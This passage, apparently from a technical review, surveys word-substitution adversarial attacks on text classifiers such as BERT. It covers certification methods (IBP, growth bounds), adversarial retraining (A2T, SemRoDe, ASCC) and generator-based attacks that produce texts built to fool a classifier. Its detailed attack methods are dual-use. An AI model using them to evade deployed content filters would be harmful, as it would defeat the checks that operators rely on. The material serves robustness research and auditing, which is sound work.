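Attacks that use changes outside the allowed set can still succeed. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) lists BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler as 10.3% without any defence, 9.5% with SAFER, 22.0% with RanMASK and 84.4% with Text-CRS, a smoothing framework from 2024. TextFooler's loose rules probably let it use words that SAFER's lists leave out. If so, the 9.5% doesn't contradict any of SAFER's certificates.

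### Transformers and large language models

BERT and today's large language models are transformers, which are hard for interval methods even when they are shallow. Their attention layers set how much each word influences the others by multiplying pairs of vectors, both of which are uncertain when words can change. IBP treats the two factors in a product as unrelated, so its bounds can be too wide. For example, the square of a number between −1 and 1 is between 0 and 1, but IBP returns −1 to 1. Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of SNLI examples for a small network with attention, but that network was far shallower than BERT.

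Tighter methods keep track of how each number depends on the input. In the example with $p$ and $q$, such a method would reduce $(p+q)/2$ to $x$ and return the correct range. But the computation required rises steeply. Xie and Alanwar ran one of these methods, CROWN, on recurrent networks with two layers of width 64, and computing a single bound took 160 to 181 seconds in one test. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of width 768. Research groups have published verifiers designed for transformers since 2020, but these too work on inputs of a fixed length, and the certificates of November 2026 are still for two-layer networks without pre-training.

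A search up to early December 2026 found no certificate against word substitution for a leading language model of 2025 or 2026. Of the methods here, an outside auditor could apply only smoothing and exhaustive checks to such a model, because the others need its weights.

### Growth bound matrices and S-GBT

Two recent papers bound the change in a network's output through its derivatives. Bouri and Saoud's growth bound matrix (GBM) has an entry $M_{ij}$ for each output $i$ and input number $j$. The entry is an upper limit on how steeply that output can change with that input, anywhere in the input range. If a swap moves the inputs from $x$ to $x' = x + \delta$, then

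$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

In "great film", the matrix entries are 2 and 1 for each word. The largest possible shifts in the embeddings are 0.5 and 0.4 for the first word and 0.1 and 0.3 for the second, so the score can fall by at most 1.9. The lower limit is therefore −0.1, which is too low to certify the text, although IBP did certify it. The matrix ignores the direction of each shift, so the bound treats both numbers as lowering the score when "film" becomes "movie", even though the shift in the second number raises it.

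Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits $T_{ijk}$ on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes themselves change:

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|.$$

For a given network, this bound is never tighter than GBM's, although the paper describes the result as tighter certified robustness. The first sum is already a valid limit, and the second can only add to it. A second-order bound could be tighter if it used the actual slopes at $x$ instead of the largest slopes anywhere.

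Both papers use the limits mainly as a penalty during training, which pushes the network towards small slopes and, in S-GBT, low curvature. This is much faster than training with IBP. For a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, one pass through the data took 25 seconds with GBM and almost five minutes with IBP.

However, the headline results are accuracies under the particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues, not certificates. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, and Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted into ten topics. Both figures belong on the right-hand side of the inequality, and a better attack could lower them.

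The 90.7% also covers only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, and the network's clean accuracy was 63.3%. Over all texts, its accuracy after the attack is about 0.633 × 0.907 = 57.4%. Whether this is better than GBM's 67.3% depends on which texts GBM's figure covers. The 2025 paper describes 1,000 randomly sampled texts and doesn't limit them to correctly classified ones. If the 67.3% covers all texts, GBM did better than S-GBT, but if it covers only correctly classified ones, GBM's accuracy over all texts falls to 49.0% and S-GBT did better.

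Neither method yields a proof for a transformer. S-GBT has formulas only for LSTMs and CNNs, and it doesn't help with common CNNs whose curvature is zero almost everywhere. Bouri and Saoud placed their networks on top of BERT, but their formulas cover only the layers above it. Changing one word alters BERT's output at every position, so a proof would also have to bound how much that output changes.

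### When an auditor should pay for a proof

The attack should come first because it usually takes less work to reject a model that way. If the valid failures it finds put the model over the release limit, a proof cannot bring it back under. A proof is useful when the model passes but the attack may have missed some failures, for example when the attack's success rate is 15% and the limit is 20%.

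Checking every one- and two-word swap is worth doing in most audits of short texts. Suppose the bank's 184 test replies that contain financial advice each have 50 replaceable words, with eight replacements per word. At 1,000 queries a second, checking all the single swaps takes just over a minute, and adding the pairs takes about four hours. The bank then knows exactly which of these replies can get past its BERT classifier with one or two listed swaps, and it doesn't have to replace the classifier to find out.

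A guarantee against any number of swaps usually means switching to a small network trained with IBP, and then the loss of ordinary accuracy matters. Jia and colleagues' CNN made 8 more errors per 100 unaltered reviews than the ordinary version. On reviews where an attacker finds the worst wording, the ordinary version made at least 92.1 errors per 100 and the provable one at most 25.8. If all errors cost the same, the provable network is certain to come out ahead once a share $h$ of the texts comes from such attackers, where

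$$66.3\,h > 8\,(1-h), \qquad h > 10.8\%.$$

If an error on an attacker's text does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the share falls to about 1.2%. A spam filter could easily meet that condition, but the bank's chatbot wouldn't, because its users aren't trying to fool it.

Smoothing suits a system that handles few texts and can run the model hundreds of times on each. Whichever method the auditor chooses, the certificate applies to one set of weights and one set of word lists. After any retraining, the auditor has to compute it again.

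## Retraining on adversarial examples

An audit produces a list of texts that fool the model. The tester can then add these texts to the training data with their correct labels and retrain the model. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this helps, and most of the methods that work better need much more computation.

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, give an objective for it, which in simplified form is

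$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\tilde{x}\in S(x)} L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $S(x)$ is the allowed set, and $L$ is the training loss, which rises as the model's confidence in the correct label $y$ falls. The inner part searches for the version of each text that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on those versions across the training texts.

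For images, a few gradient steps solve the inner problem of finding the most harmful change well enough, but for text the search has to go through combinations of words. Dong and colleagues put the average number of combinations at $6^{108}$, or about $10^{84}$, for an IMDB review and $6.5^4$, or about 1,800, for an SNLI sentence pair. Jin and colleagues measured 1,134 queries per review for TextFooler. At that rate, attacking all 25,000 IMDB training reviews once would take about 28 million runs of the model, compared with 25,000 for an ordinary pass through the data. The adversarial examples also go out of date, because every update of the weights can change which versions of a text do the most harm.

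Even an expensive search falls short of the true maximum. An attack usually returns the first version that flips the label, so training lowers the loss on the versions it found and may leave worse ones untouched. (Training with interval bounds avoids this by lowering an upper limit on the loss, but it only works well on small networks.)

Researchers have tried to save computation by running the search only once, using a faster attack, and searching among embeddings, where gradients work as they do for images.

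### Adding a fixed batch

The simplest approach is to attack the trained model, add the successful examples to the training data and train a new model. Jin and colleagues reported that this made models harder to attack, although Alzantot and colleagues had earlier found no benefit.

In a larger test, Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on the 9,595 training reviews in MR. It produced 7,382 adversarial examples under its own loose rules and 825 under the strict rules of TFAdjusted. They added each set to a separate copy of the training data and fine-tuned BERT on each copy for 10 epochs (passes through the data), repeating the training with five random seeds. They then ran both attacks on 1,000 test reviews and found no significant change in robustness. The loose examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, and the strict ones slightly raised it.

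Chance could explain why the earlier papers disagreed. Robustness varied a lot between the five seeds and even between epochs of the same run. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each dataset and happened to get a robust one.

Wrong labels could explain the small loss of accuracy. If the tester adds $\gamma$ examples per original text and a share $v$ of them is valid, the share of the enlarged training set with a false label is

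$$\frac{\gamma(1-v)}{1+\gamma}.$$

For the loose batch, $\gamma$ is 0.77. Readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave 86% of TextFooler's texts the original label. At that rate, about 6% of the set would have false labels. But the strict examples kept their meaning much better and didn't improve robustness either. There may have been too few of them.

Another explanation is that the examples were made to fool a different model from the one later trained on them. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so its examples tend to lie just past the point where the attacked model changes its answer. Morris and colleagues then discarded that model and fine-tuned a fresh BERT, which will change its answer at somewhat different points. Alzantot and colleagues' result fits this explanation, because their new model resisted only the altered reviews it had trained on.

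Out-of-date examples can't be the whole problem, though. Hauser and colleagues made BERT much harder to attack by training it on randomly chosen neighbouring words, which aren't chosen to fool any particular model. Training on many varied changes may matter more than training on a few harmful ones.

The effect also seems to depend on the type of model. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) added TextFooler examples made from about a tenth of the MR training texts. BERT's accuracy after a new TextFooler attack fell from 13.8% to 11.8%, while RoBERTa's rose from 12.0% to 21.4%. Retraining on a fixed batch could therefore raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, and a tester needs several training runs to tell which.

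### A2T and regenerating the examples

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, keep the examples up to date by attacking the model again before each epoch. Their method, A2T (Attacking to Training), works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model for one epoch on the original texts.
2. Shuffle the texts and attack the current model on one after another, until the successful examples number 20% of the training set or the texts run out. Skip any text on which the attack fails.
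3. Add the examples to the original texts, with the original labels, and train for one epoch.
4. Discard the examples and return to step 2. Yoo and Qi do three rounds.

The loss for a text and its altered version is the sum

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y),$$

where $A$ is the attack. Yoo and Qi set $\alpha$ to 1, so an altered text counts as much as an original.

The attack itself is a faster relative of TextFooler. It ranks the words by gradient, using

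$$I_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1,$$

which adds up the sizes of all the numbers in the gradient at word $i$. This avoids the separate run per word that TextFooler needs. The replacements are near neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, and A2T looks these up once for the whole vocabulary and stores them. To compare sentences, it uses a version of DistilBERT that needs a tenth of the memory of Google's encoder, which can take up 9 gigabytes.

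On 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds and A2T took 5,988. Switching TextFooler to gradient ranking cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so the ranking accounts for most of the difference. Yoo and Qi run the attack once per epoch rather than between weight updates, because the attack needs its own neural network and one graphics processor doesn't have enough memory to run it and train BERT at the same time.

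The table shows success rates against BERT before and after A2T training, in percent. The last row gives BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
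| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |
| *Accuracy* | 94.0 → 94.5 | 85.4 → 85.6 | 96.3 → 96.7 | 90.3 → 90.2 |

Retraining clearly made the models more robust to the attack that produced the examples, with almost no loss of accuracy. IMDB is the only dataset where it also led to large gains in robustness against all the other attacks. TextFooler's success rate barely changed on MR and rose by two points on Yelp.

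A2T follows much stricter rules than TextFooler, so TextFooler can still use many word replacements that were absent from the model's training. Some of TextFooler's successful attacks are also invalid, and training should not remove those.

Yoo and Qi also tested the retrained BERT on 1,000 examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT. On IMDB, it classified 94.0% of the old TextFooler examples correctly, but a new TextFooler attack succeeded on 66.0% of reviews. On MR, it classified 57.6% of the old examples correctly, and the new attack succeeded on 90.6% of reviews. A company that tests its retrained model only on the failures from the first audit will greatly overestimate its robustness.

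Making more adversarial examples doesn't seem to help beyond a certain point. Yoo and Qi varied their number from 0% to 100% of the IMDB training set, and 20% gave the most robust model. The examples also become harder to find as the model improves. At the final attack success rate of 12.7%, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would yield about 2,500 examples, fewer than the 4,000 needed to reach 20%.

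### Replacements from a masked language model

Yoo and Qi tried a second version, A2T-MLM, which takes its replacements from BERT's word predictions. It lowered accuracy on unaltered texts in every case. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.3% to 87.9%, and the accuracy of a model trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB fell from 88.3% to 85.0%. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose from 55.9% to 67.7%.

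The likely cause is false labels. A masked language model may replace "good" with "bad" in a positive review. If the new text keeps its old label, training on it teaches the classifier that both words are praise. The classifier can then look robust because it keeps its old answer when an attack makes the same swap. This may explain some of A2T-MLM's better results against BAE, which also uses a masked language model. On SNLI, A2T-MLM cut BAE's success rate from 76.7% to 60.9%, while A2T hardly changed it.

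This explanation does not fit all the gains. TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa on IMDB fell from 95.2% to 72.9% with A2T-MLM but only to 82.4% with A2T, even though TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors.

Filtering the proposed replacements may prevent most of the harm to accuracy. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, also took replacements from BERT, but discarded any whose counter-fitted vector had a cosine similarity below 0.5 with the original word's. Their training left accuracy almost unchanged.

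They also generated new examples more often, once for every batch, the small group of texts used for each weight update. They could do this because their attack, a version of the one by Meng and Wattenhofer that ranks words by gradient, alters many texts in parallel. The table shows attack success rates against BERT, in percent, before and after training.

| Attack | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | DBpedia |
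| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 87.6 → 25.1 | 94.3 → 52.4 | 99.0 → 75.3 | 79.3 → 16.5 |
| PWWS | 63.6 → 26.1 | 97.0 → 62.7 | 99.2 → 79.1 | 46.7 → 17.7 |
| BAE | 17.9 → 10.7 | 42.1 → 22.2 | 54.0 → 35.1 | 14.3 → 10.9 |
| *Accuracy* | 94.2 → 94.4 | 97.1 → 96.2 | 92.3 → 92.0 | 99.2 → 99.0 |

These gains are much larger than A2T's on Yelp. Refreshing the examples with every batch may explain the difference, but Meng and colleagues also allowed looser replacements, trained on a different amount of data and capped the number of words an attack could change. They didn't test MR, where A2T gained least.

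An earlier experiment by Meng and Wattenhofer suggests that the loss of accuracy from retraining depends on the data. They retrained small networks on adversarial examples regenerated every epoch, and the attack's success rate gradually fell. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell for IMDB but not for AG News.

Before fine-tuning BERT, Meng and colleagues also trained it without labels to produce similar vectors for an original text and its altered version, and dissimilar vectors for different texts. With ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 99.0% to 87.8%. With adversarial training, the rate was 74.4%, only about one point lower than with adversarial training alone.

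### Perturbing embeddings

An attack that works on embeddings can shift them by any small amount. Let $X$ be the embeddings of a text and $\delta$ the shift. One step of the search is

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta + \mu\, \nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, X+\delta, y)\right).$$

The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and $\mu$ sets the size of the step. If the shift becomes longer than $\epsilon$, the function $\Pi$ shortens it to length $\epsilon$. After a few steps, the model trains on $X+\delta$ with the original label.

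FreeLB (2019) makes better use of these steps. The backward pass that computes the gradient for $\delta$ can also compute gradients for the weights, so FreeLB collects the weight gradients at every step and applies their average in one update. FreeLB++ (2021) allows a larger $\epsilon$.

The shifted vectors usually match no word, and $\epsilon is hard to choose. Formento and colleagues point out that swapping one word for another moves the embedding much further than ordinary adversarial training does. A small $\epsilon$ therefore excludes many real synonyms, while a large one can let the shift reach an unrelated word. After about 30 large steps of FreeLB++, a report that Tiger Woods "already lost out on the majors" turned into "strong lost partners love the majors".

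ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), from 2021, builds the search region from the synonyms themselves. It represents position $i$ by a weighted mixture of the embeddings of its allowed words,

$$\hat{e}_i = \sum_{w \in S_i(x)} \lambda_{iw}\, e_w, \qquad \lambda_{iw} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{w} \lambda_{iw} = 1,$$

and uses gradients to find the weights $\lambda$ that raise the loss most. The possible mixtures fill the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In the "great film" example, an equal mixture of "great" and "fine" has the embedding (0.75, 0.15). The point (0.5, 0.6), which loosened the interval bound there, lies outside the hull.

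Most mixtures still don't match any word, so ASCC also favours weights that concentrate on one synonym. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), another 2021 method, uses the same kind of hull but draws the mixtures at random and adds them to the training data.

Dong and colleagues applied ASCC to BERT and found that it pulled the weights far from their pre-trained values. They argue that the model was losing useful knowledge of language from pre-training. Their method, RIFT, adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping its text vectors informative about those of the original pre-trained BERT. RIFT also changes the inner search to look for the altered text whose predicted probabilities differ most from those for the original text. This search doesn't use the correct label, because an attack that does can leave traces of the label in the altered text, which the model may learn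 as a shortcut.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on IMDB, in percent.

| Training | Unaltered | After genetic attack | After PWWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| ASCC | 78.1 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 |

ASCC nearly doubled accuracy under the genetic attack, and RIFT added 2.4 points. But these attacks used replacements from the same synonym lists that define the hulls, so the test provides little evidence of robustness to other replacements.

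Ordinary BERT gets about 93% on IMDB in the other experiments here, so ASCC lowers accuracy on ordinary texts by about 15 points, which is a large loss. It raises accuracy under the genetic attack by 36.7 points. If all errors are equally bad, ASCC is worth using only when more than about 29% of the texts come from attackers. It could suit a heavily attacked spam filter, but not the bank's check on its own chatbot.

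### Word changes compared with embedding changes

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared both approaches on a small BERT. For embedding methods, they used two simple procedures, each with three gradient steps. PGD-AT searches for the embedding shift that most raises the loss on the correct label, while LDS searches for the one that most changes the model's prediction, whatever the label. They also tested back-translation, which translates each training text into another language and back without trying to fool the model.

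Attack success in the table is the average over TextFooler, A2T, BAE and particle swarm.

| Training | Attack success, MR | Attack success, IMDB | Accuracy, MR | Accuracy, IMDB | Minutes, IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 79 |
| A2T | 56.1% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 92.6% | 1,601 |
| A2T-MLM | 57.2% | 49.2% | 83.9% | 92.7% | 1,494 |
| BERT-Attack examples | 56.1% | 52.6% | 84.6% | 92.6% | 1,495 |
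| PGD-AT | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 158 |
| LDS | 61.5% | 71.4% | 86.5% | 93.2% | 163 |
| Back-translation | 56.5% | 41.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 211 |

Training on word changes made the model harder to attack than training on embedding changes did, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered text. PGD-AT raised accuracy on both datasets and on Yelp reviews, which come from a different source. A model trained on MR classified 87.1% of Yelp reviews correctly with ordinary training, 88.2% with PGD-AT and 83.6% with A2T.

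The embedding methods worked well against attacks that use close synonyms. On MR, PGD-AT cut the A2T attack's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9%, a bigger drop than A2T training achieved. But TextFooler's success rate on IMDB rose from 80.6% to 94.7%. Training on small embedding shifts probably prepares a model for nearby words but not for the more distant ones that TextFooler allows.

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on word changes gives better robustness than training on embedding changes or non-adversarial data. Their back-translation results don't support the claim about non-adversarial data. Back-translation matched the best word-level methods on MR and beat them by 7.6 points on IMDB, took about a seventh of the time, and barely reduced accuracy. The researchers think long reviews let the translator vary the wording more. Back-translation did less well in Yoo and Qi's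 tests, where it cut the A2T attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%, compared with 12.7% for A2T training. Yoo and Qi didn't test back-translation against TextFooler.

The two papers also report conflicting results for A2T. Yoo and Qi found that it lowered TextFooler's success rate on IMDB by 19 points and slightly raised accuracy. In the later comparison, TextFooler's success rate rose from 80.6% to 86.5% and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The BERT models differed in size, which may explain part of the difference, but neither result reliably predicts how A2T would affect a third model.

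### SemRoDe and newer methods

Formento and colleagues looked at the vectors that BERT computes just before choosing a label. The altered texts formed clusters separate from the originals, so a two-label task had four clusters. SemRoDe trains the model to bring the altered and original groups together. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{base}} + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \varphi(h_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \varphi(\tilde{h}_j) \right\rVert^2,$$

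where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary loss on the original texts, $h_i$ and $\tilde{h}_j$ are the vectors of original and altered texts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The function $\varphi$ maps each vector to a longer list of features, so that the comparison covers more than the two groups' average positions. This measure of distance is called maximum mean discrepancy.

SemRoDe attacks 10% of the training texts once, at the start of training. The table shows BERT's accuracy on MR, in percent, before and after each of four attacks. DSRM is a 2023 method that shifts embeddings when the training loss falls below a threshold. In these tests, TextBugger replaces words using GloVe vectors.

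| Training | Unaltered | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| Fixed TextFooler batch | 85.6 | 21.0 | 31.6 | 11.8 | 4.0 |
| A2T | 86.8 | 18.0 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 16.4 | 3.8 |
| DSRM | 87.6 | 25.6 | 32.6 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| SemRoDe with TextFooler examples | 85.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |

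SemRoDe did best against all four attacks, including three that weren't used to generate its training examples. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 12.0% to 54.8%. Generating the examples and training on them took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 9 times for A2T and 13 times for FreeLB++.

SemRoDe also trains the model on a fixed batch of adversarial examples, which are out of date after the first updates. Formento and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they generated new examples every epoch. How training uses the examples seems to matter at least as much as how recently they were generated.

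The result depends on the measure of distance. With plain Euclidean distance, accuracy after TextFooler fell to 8.0%, below that of ordinary training. SemRoDe also ignores labels when it brings the groups together, so the added term doesn't stop an altered positive review from ending up among the negative ones, a weakness Formento and colleagues acknowledge. Invalid examples can still do harm even though their labels are ignored, because the method pulls a text with a changed meaning towards the originals.

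Bouri and colleagues' growth-bound penalties (2025, 2026) also make networks less sensitive to changes in the embeddings. They tested smaller networks against different attacks, so it is unclear from the published figures whether the penalties would beat SemRoDe on BERT.

### A recipe for retraining

The tester should start with random allowed swaps and back-translation, which need no attack and did as well as adversarial examples in some experiments. They also suit the bank, because its chatbot doesn't search for the wording that does the most harm. If a search still finds too many valid failures after this retraining, A2T or SemRoDe is a reasonable next step for a BERT-sized classifier.

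**Labels.** Before training, people should read about 200 of the altered texts, following the same protocol as in an audit. If the number of examples equals 20% of the original training set, at least 88% of them must be valid to keep false labels below 2% of the enlarged set. If fewer pass, the tester should raise the word-similarity threshold or stop the attack from changing the words that decide the label, then sample again. With A2T, a second sample from the last round is worth reading, because a growing share of the attack's remaining successes may be invalid as the model learns to handle valid changes.

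**Share of the data.** Adversarial examples equal to 10% or 20% of the training set are enough to start with. SemRoDe used 10% and A2T used 20%, and larger shares brought A2T no benefit on IMDB. The original texts should stay in the training set. If one label matters most, as financial advice does for the bank, the tester can attack more texts with that label but should also attack some with other labels, so that the model doesn't learn to treat odd wording as a sign of advice.

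A2T needs new adversarial examples every epoch, and a fast enough attack can generate them for every training batch, while SemRoDe can keep using its first set. Someone with time to generate only one set of ordinary adversarial examples should expect little benefit, and would do best to make them varied.

To decide when to stop training and which version to keep, the tester attacks the same 500 held-out validation texts after each epoch and records accuracy before and after the attack. The tester keeps the version with the highest after-attack accuracy among those that have lost no more than, say, one percentage point of ordinary accuracy. Training can stop after two epochs in a row without improvement. Dong and colleagues also used accuracy under attack to choose their stopping point.

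The whole procedure needs at least three random seeds, preferably five, because a single lucky run can make a poor method look successful. The final test can't reuse the 500 validation texts, since the tester used them to pick the winner. It needs new texts and at least one held-out attack. The tester also needs to check that the model's confidence scores haven't merely become too extreme to guide the attack's search.

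## Training a text generator against the model

TextFooler and A2T run a new search for every text they alter, and A2T repeats those searches in every round of training. A developer can instead train a second network to write texts that the model gets wrong. The training takes time, but afterwards the network writes each text without a search, and some designs don't need an original text.

A text written from scratch is not strictly a word-level adversarial example, because it has no original and no allowed set. The developer treats the label requested from the network as the correct one. If the developer asks for a negative review and the network writes a positive one, a classifier that labels it positive is correct, but a program that only compares labels will count an error.

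### Generative adversarial networks

Most of the early designs build on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and co-workers introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks with opposite goals. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an artificial text or image. The discriminator $D$ receives a mixture of real and artificial items and estimates the probability that each is real. Both train on one objective:

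$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Suppose the discriminator gives real reviews a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.2. The objective is then log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. Training the discriminator raises the objective, and training the generator lowers it. If the generated reviews become so realistic that the discriminator gives every review a probability of 0.5, the objective falls to −1.39.

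Wong (2017) points out in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* that "adversarial" has two meanings here. In a GAN, it refers to the contest between the two networks, while an adversarial example is a text that fools a classifier. A plain GAN is trained to imitate its training data, not to fool a classifier, so to get adversarial examples the developer has to add a third network, the classifier under test.

The discriminator estimates whether a text is real, while the classifier assigns a label such as positive or negative. The discriminator keeps learning while the generator trains, but the classifier's weights normally stay frozen so that the developer can find its current errors. A useful generated text passes as real and gets the wrong label from the classifier. Even then, its true label may not be the one the developer requested. For example, a discriminator trained on all reviews together would accept a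 glowing review when the developer asked for a negative one, because the review looks real.

### Why choosing words blocks gradients

A generator writes by computing a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then picking one. Suppose it gives "good" 50%, "fine" 30% and "bad" 20%, and picks the most likely. If a small change to its weights raises "fine" to 31%, it still picks "good" and the classifier's answer stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero and can't be used to adjust the generator.

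The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of words. If $u_k$ is the generator's score for word $k$, the weight of that word is

$$\tilde{o}_k = \frac{\exp((u_k + g_k)/t)}{\sum_j \exp((u_j + g_j)/t)},$$

where $g_k$ is random noise and $t$ is a setting called the temperature. The classifier receives the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by $\tilde{o}_k$. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so gradients can flow from the classifier back to the generator. Without the noise, a temperature of 1 would leave the weights at 50%, 30% and 20%, and a temperature of 0.1 would give "good" 99.4%. A low temperature brings the mixture close to a real word but also brings back part of the original problem, because the weights then hardly respond to small changes. The method also requires white-box access.

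Reinforcement learning needs only the classifier's confidence scores. The generator writes a complete text, and the developer's program computes a reward $R$ that is high if the classifier gives the text the wrong label. The generator's weights then move in the direction

$$(R - b)\sum_{t}\nabla \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. If a text earned more than the average, this makes every word in it more likely next time. The drawback is that a whole text gets a single reward, so training has to work out from many attempts which words earned it.

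A third way around the problem is to keep the generator fixed and search over its input vectors. These vectors are continuous, unlike words, and nearby ones usually produce similar sentences.

### Writing fake reviews from scratch

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, used Gumbel-softmax against a convolutional network that classifies film reviews. (This is a different group from the one behind PWWS.) Their procedure has five steps:

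1. Train the generator, a variational autoencoder, on labelled reviews. Its first half, the encoder, turns a review into a vector $z$ with some random noise added. Its second half, the decoder, receives $z$ and a vector for the desired label and tries to reproduce the review.
2. Freeze the classifier, feed it the decoder's output, and add a loss that falls as the classifier's confidence in the wrong label rises.
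3. Add one discriminator for each label. The discriminator for "negative" compares real negative reviews with the generator's attempts at negative reviews.
4. Train the discriminators and the generator in turn.
5. To produce a new text, draw a random $z$, choose a label and run the decoder.

The generator's total loss is

$$L_{\text{VAE}} + \phi\, L_{\text{adv}} + \sum_k L_{\text{disc}}^{k}.$$

The first term keeps the decoder fluent and the vectors close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that the decoder can handle a random draw in step 5. The second term rewards fooling the classifier and is weighted by $\phi$. The third comes from the discriminators.

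Each label has its own discriminator. The "negative" discriminator sees only negative real reviews, so it can easily recognise a glowing review as fake. Ren and colleagues tested the system with and without the discriminators and read samples of 100 texts to see which were valid.

| Reviews | Discriminators | Generated texts that fooled the classifier | Valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR | Yes | 90.2% | 75% |
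| MR | No | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 12% |

Without the discriminators, the generator simply put words like "bad" into reviews that were supposed to be positive. That version looked better if judged only by its higher success rate. Even with the discriminators, about a quarter of the texts were invalid, with a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points.

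Unlike TextFooler's, these success rates are the percentage of generated texts that the classifier got wrong, so they don't measure how many real reviews have a harmful version. The system can also rewrite real reviews by running them through the encoder first. This succeeded on 87.1% of MR reviews and 92.8% of IMDB reviews, about two points more than TextBugger on each. But Ren and colleagues give validity figures only for texts generated from scratch.

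Retraining used the original training data plus 4,000 generated texts for MR and 8,000 for IMDB. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed stable, and accuracy on new generated texts rose from 0% to over 90%. At a validity rate of 75%, about 8% of the enlarged MR training set could have had wrong labels.

The test texts came from the same generator, which makes the 90% hard to interpret. All of them fooled the old classifier, and there are only two labels, so a new classifier could score well by recognising the generator's style and giving the opposite of the old classifier's answer. Testing whether it had become more robust in general would have required another attack, such as TextFooler.

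### Searching near a real sentence

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept their generator fixed once it had learned to write. They trained a GAN on unlabelled sentences, with no classifier involved, and then an inverter $I$ that turns a sentence into a vector from which the generator can roughly rebuild it. For a sentence $x$ and a classifier $f$, their adversarial example is

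$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \lVert \tilde{z} - I(x)\rVert \;\text{ such that }\; f(G(\tilde{z})) \neq f(x).$$

The search draws random vectors close to $I(x)$, turns each into a sentence and queries the classifier. If none of the sentences changes the label, it draws vectors from slightly further away. This search doesn't need the classifier's weights, but it has to query the classifier for every text. The generator of Ren and colleagues needs the weights during training and makes no queries afterwards.

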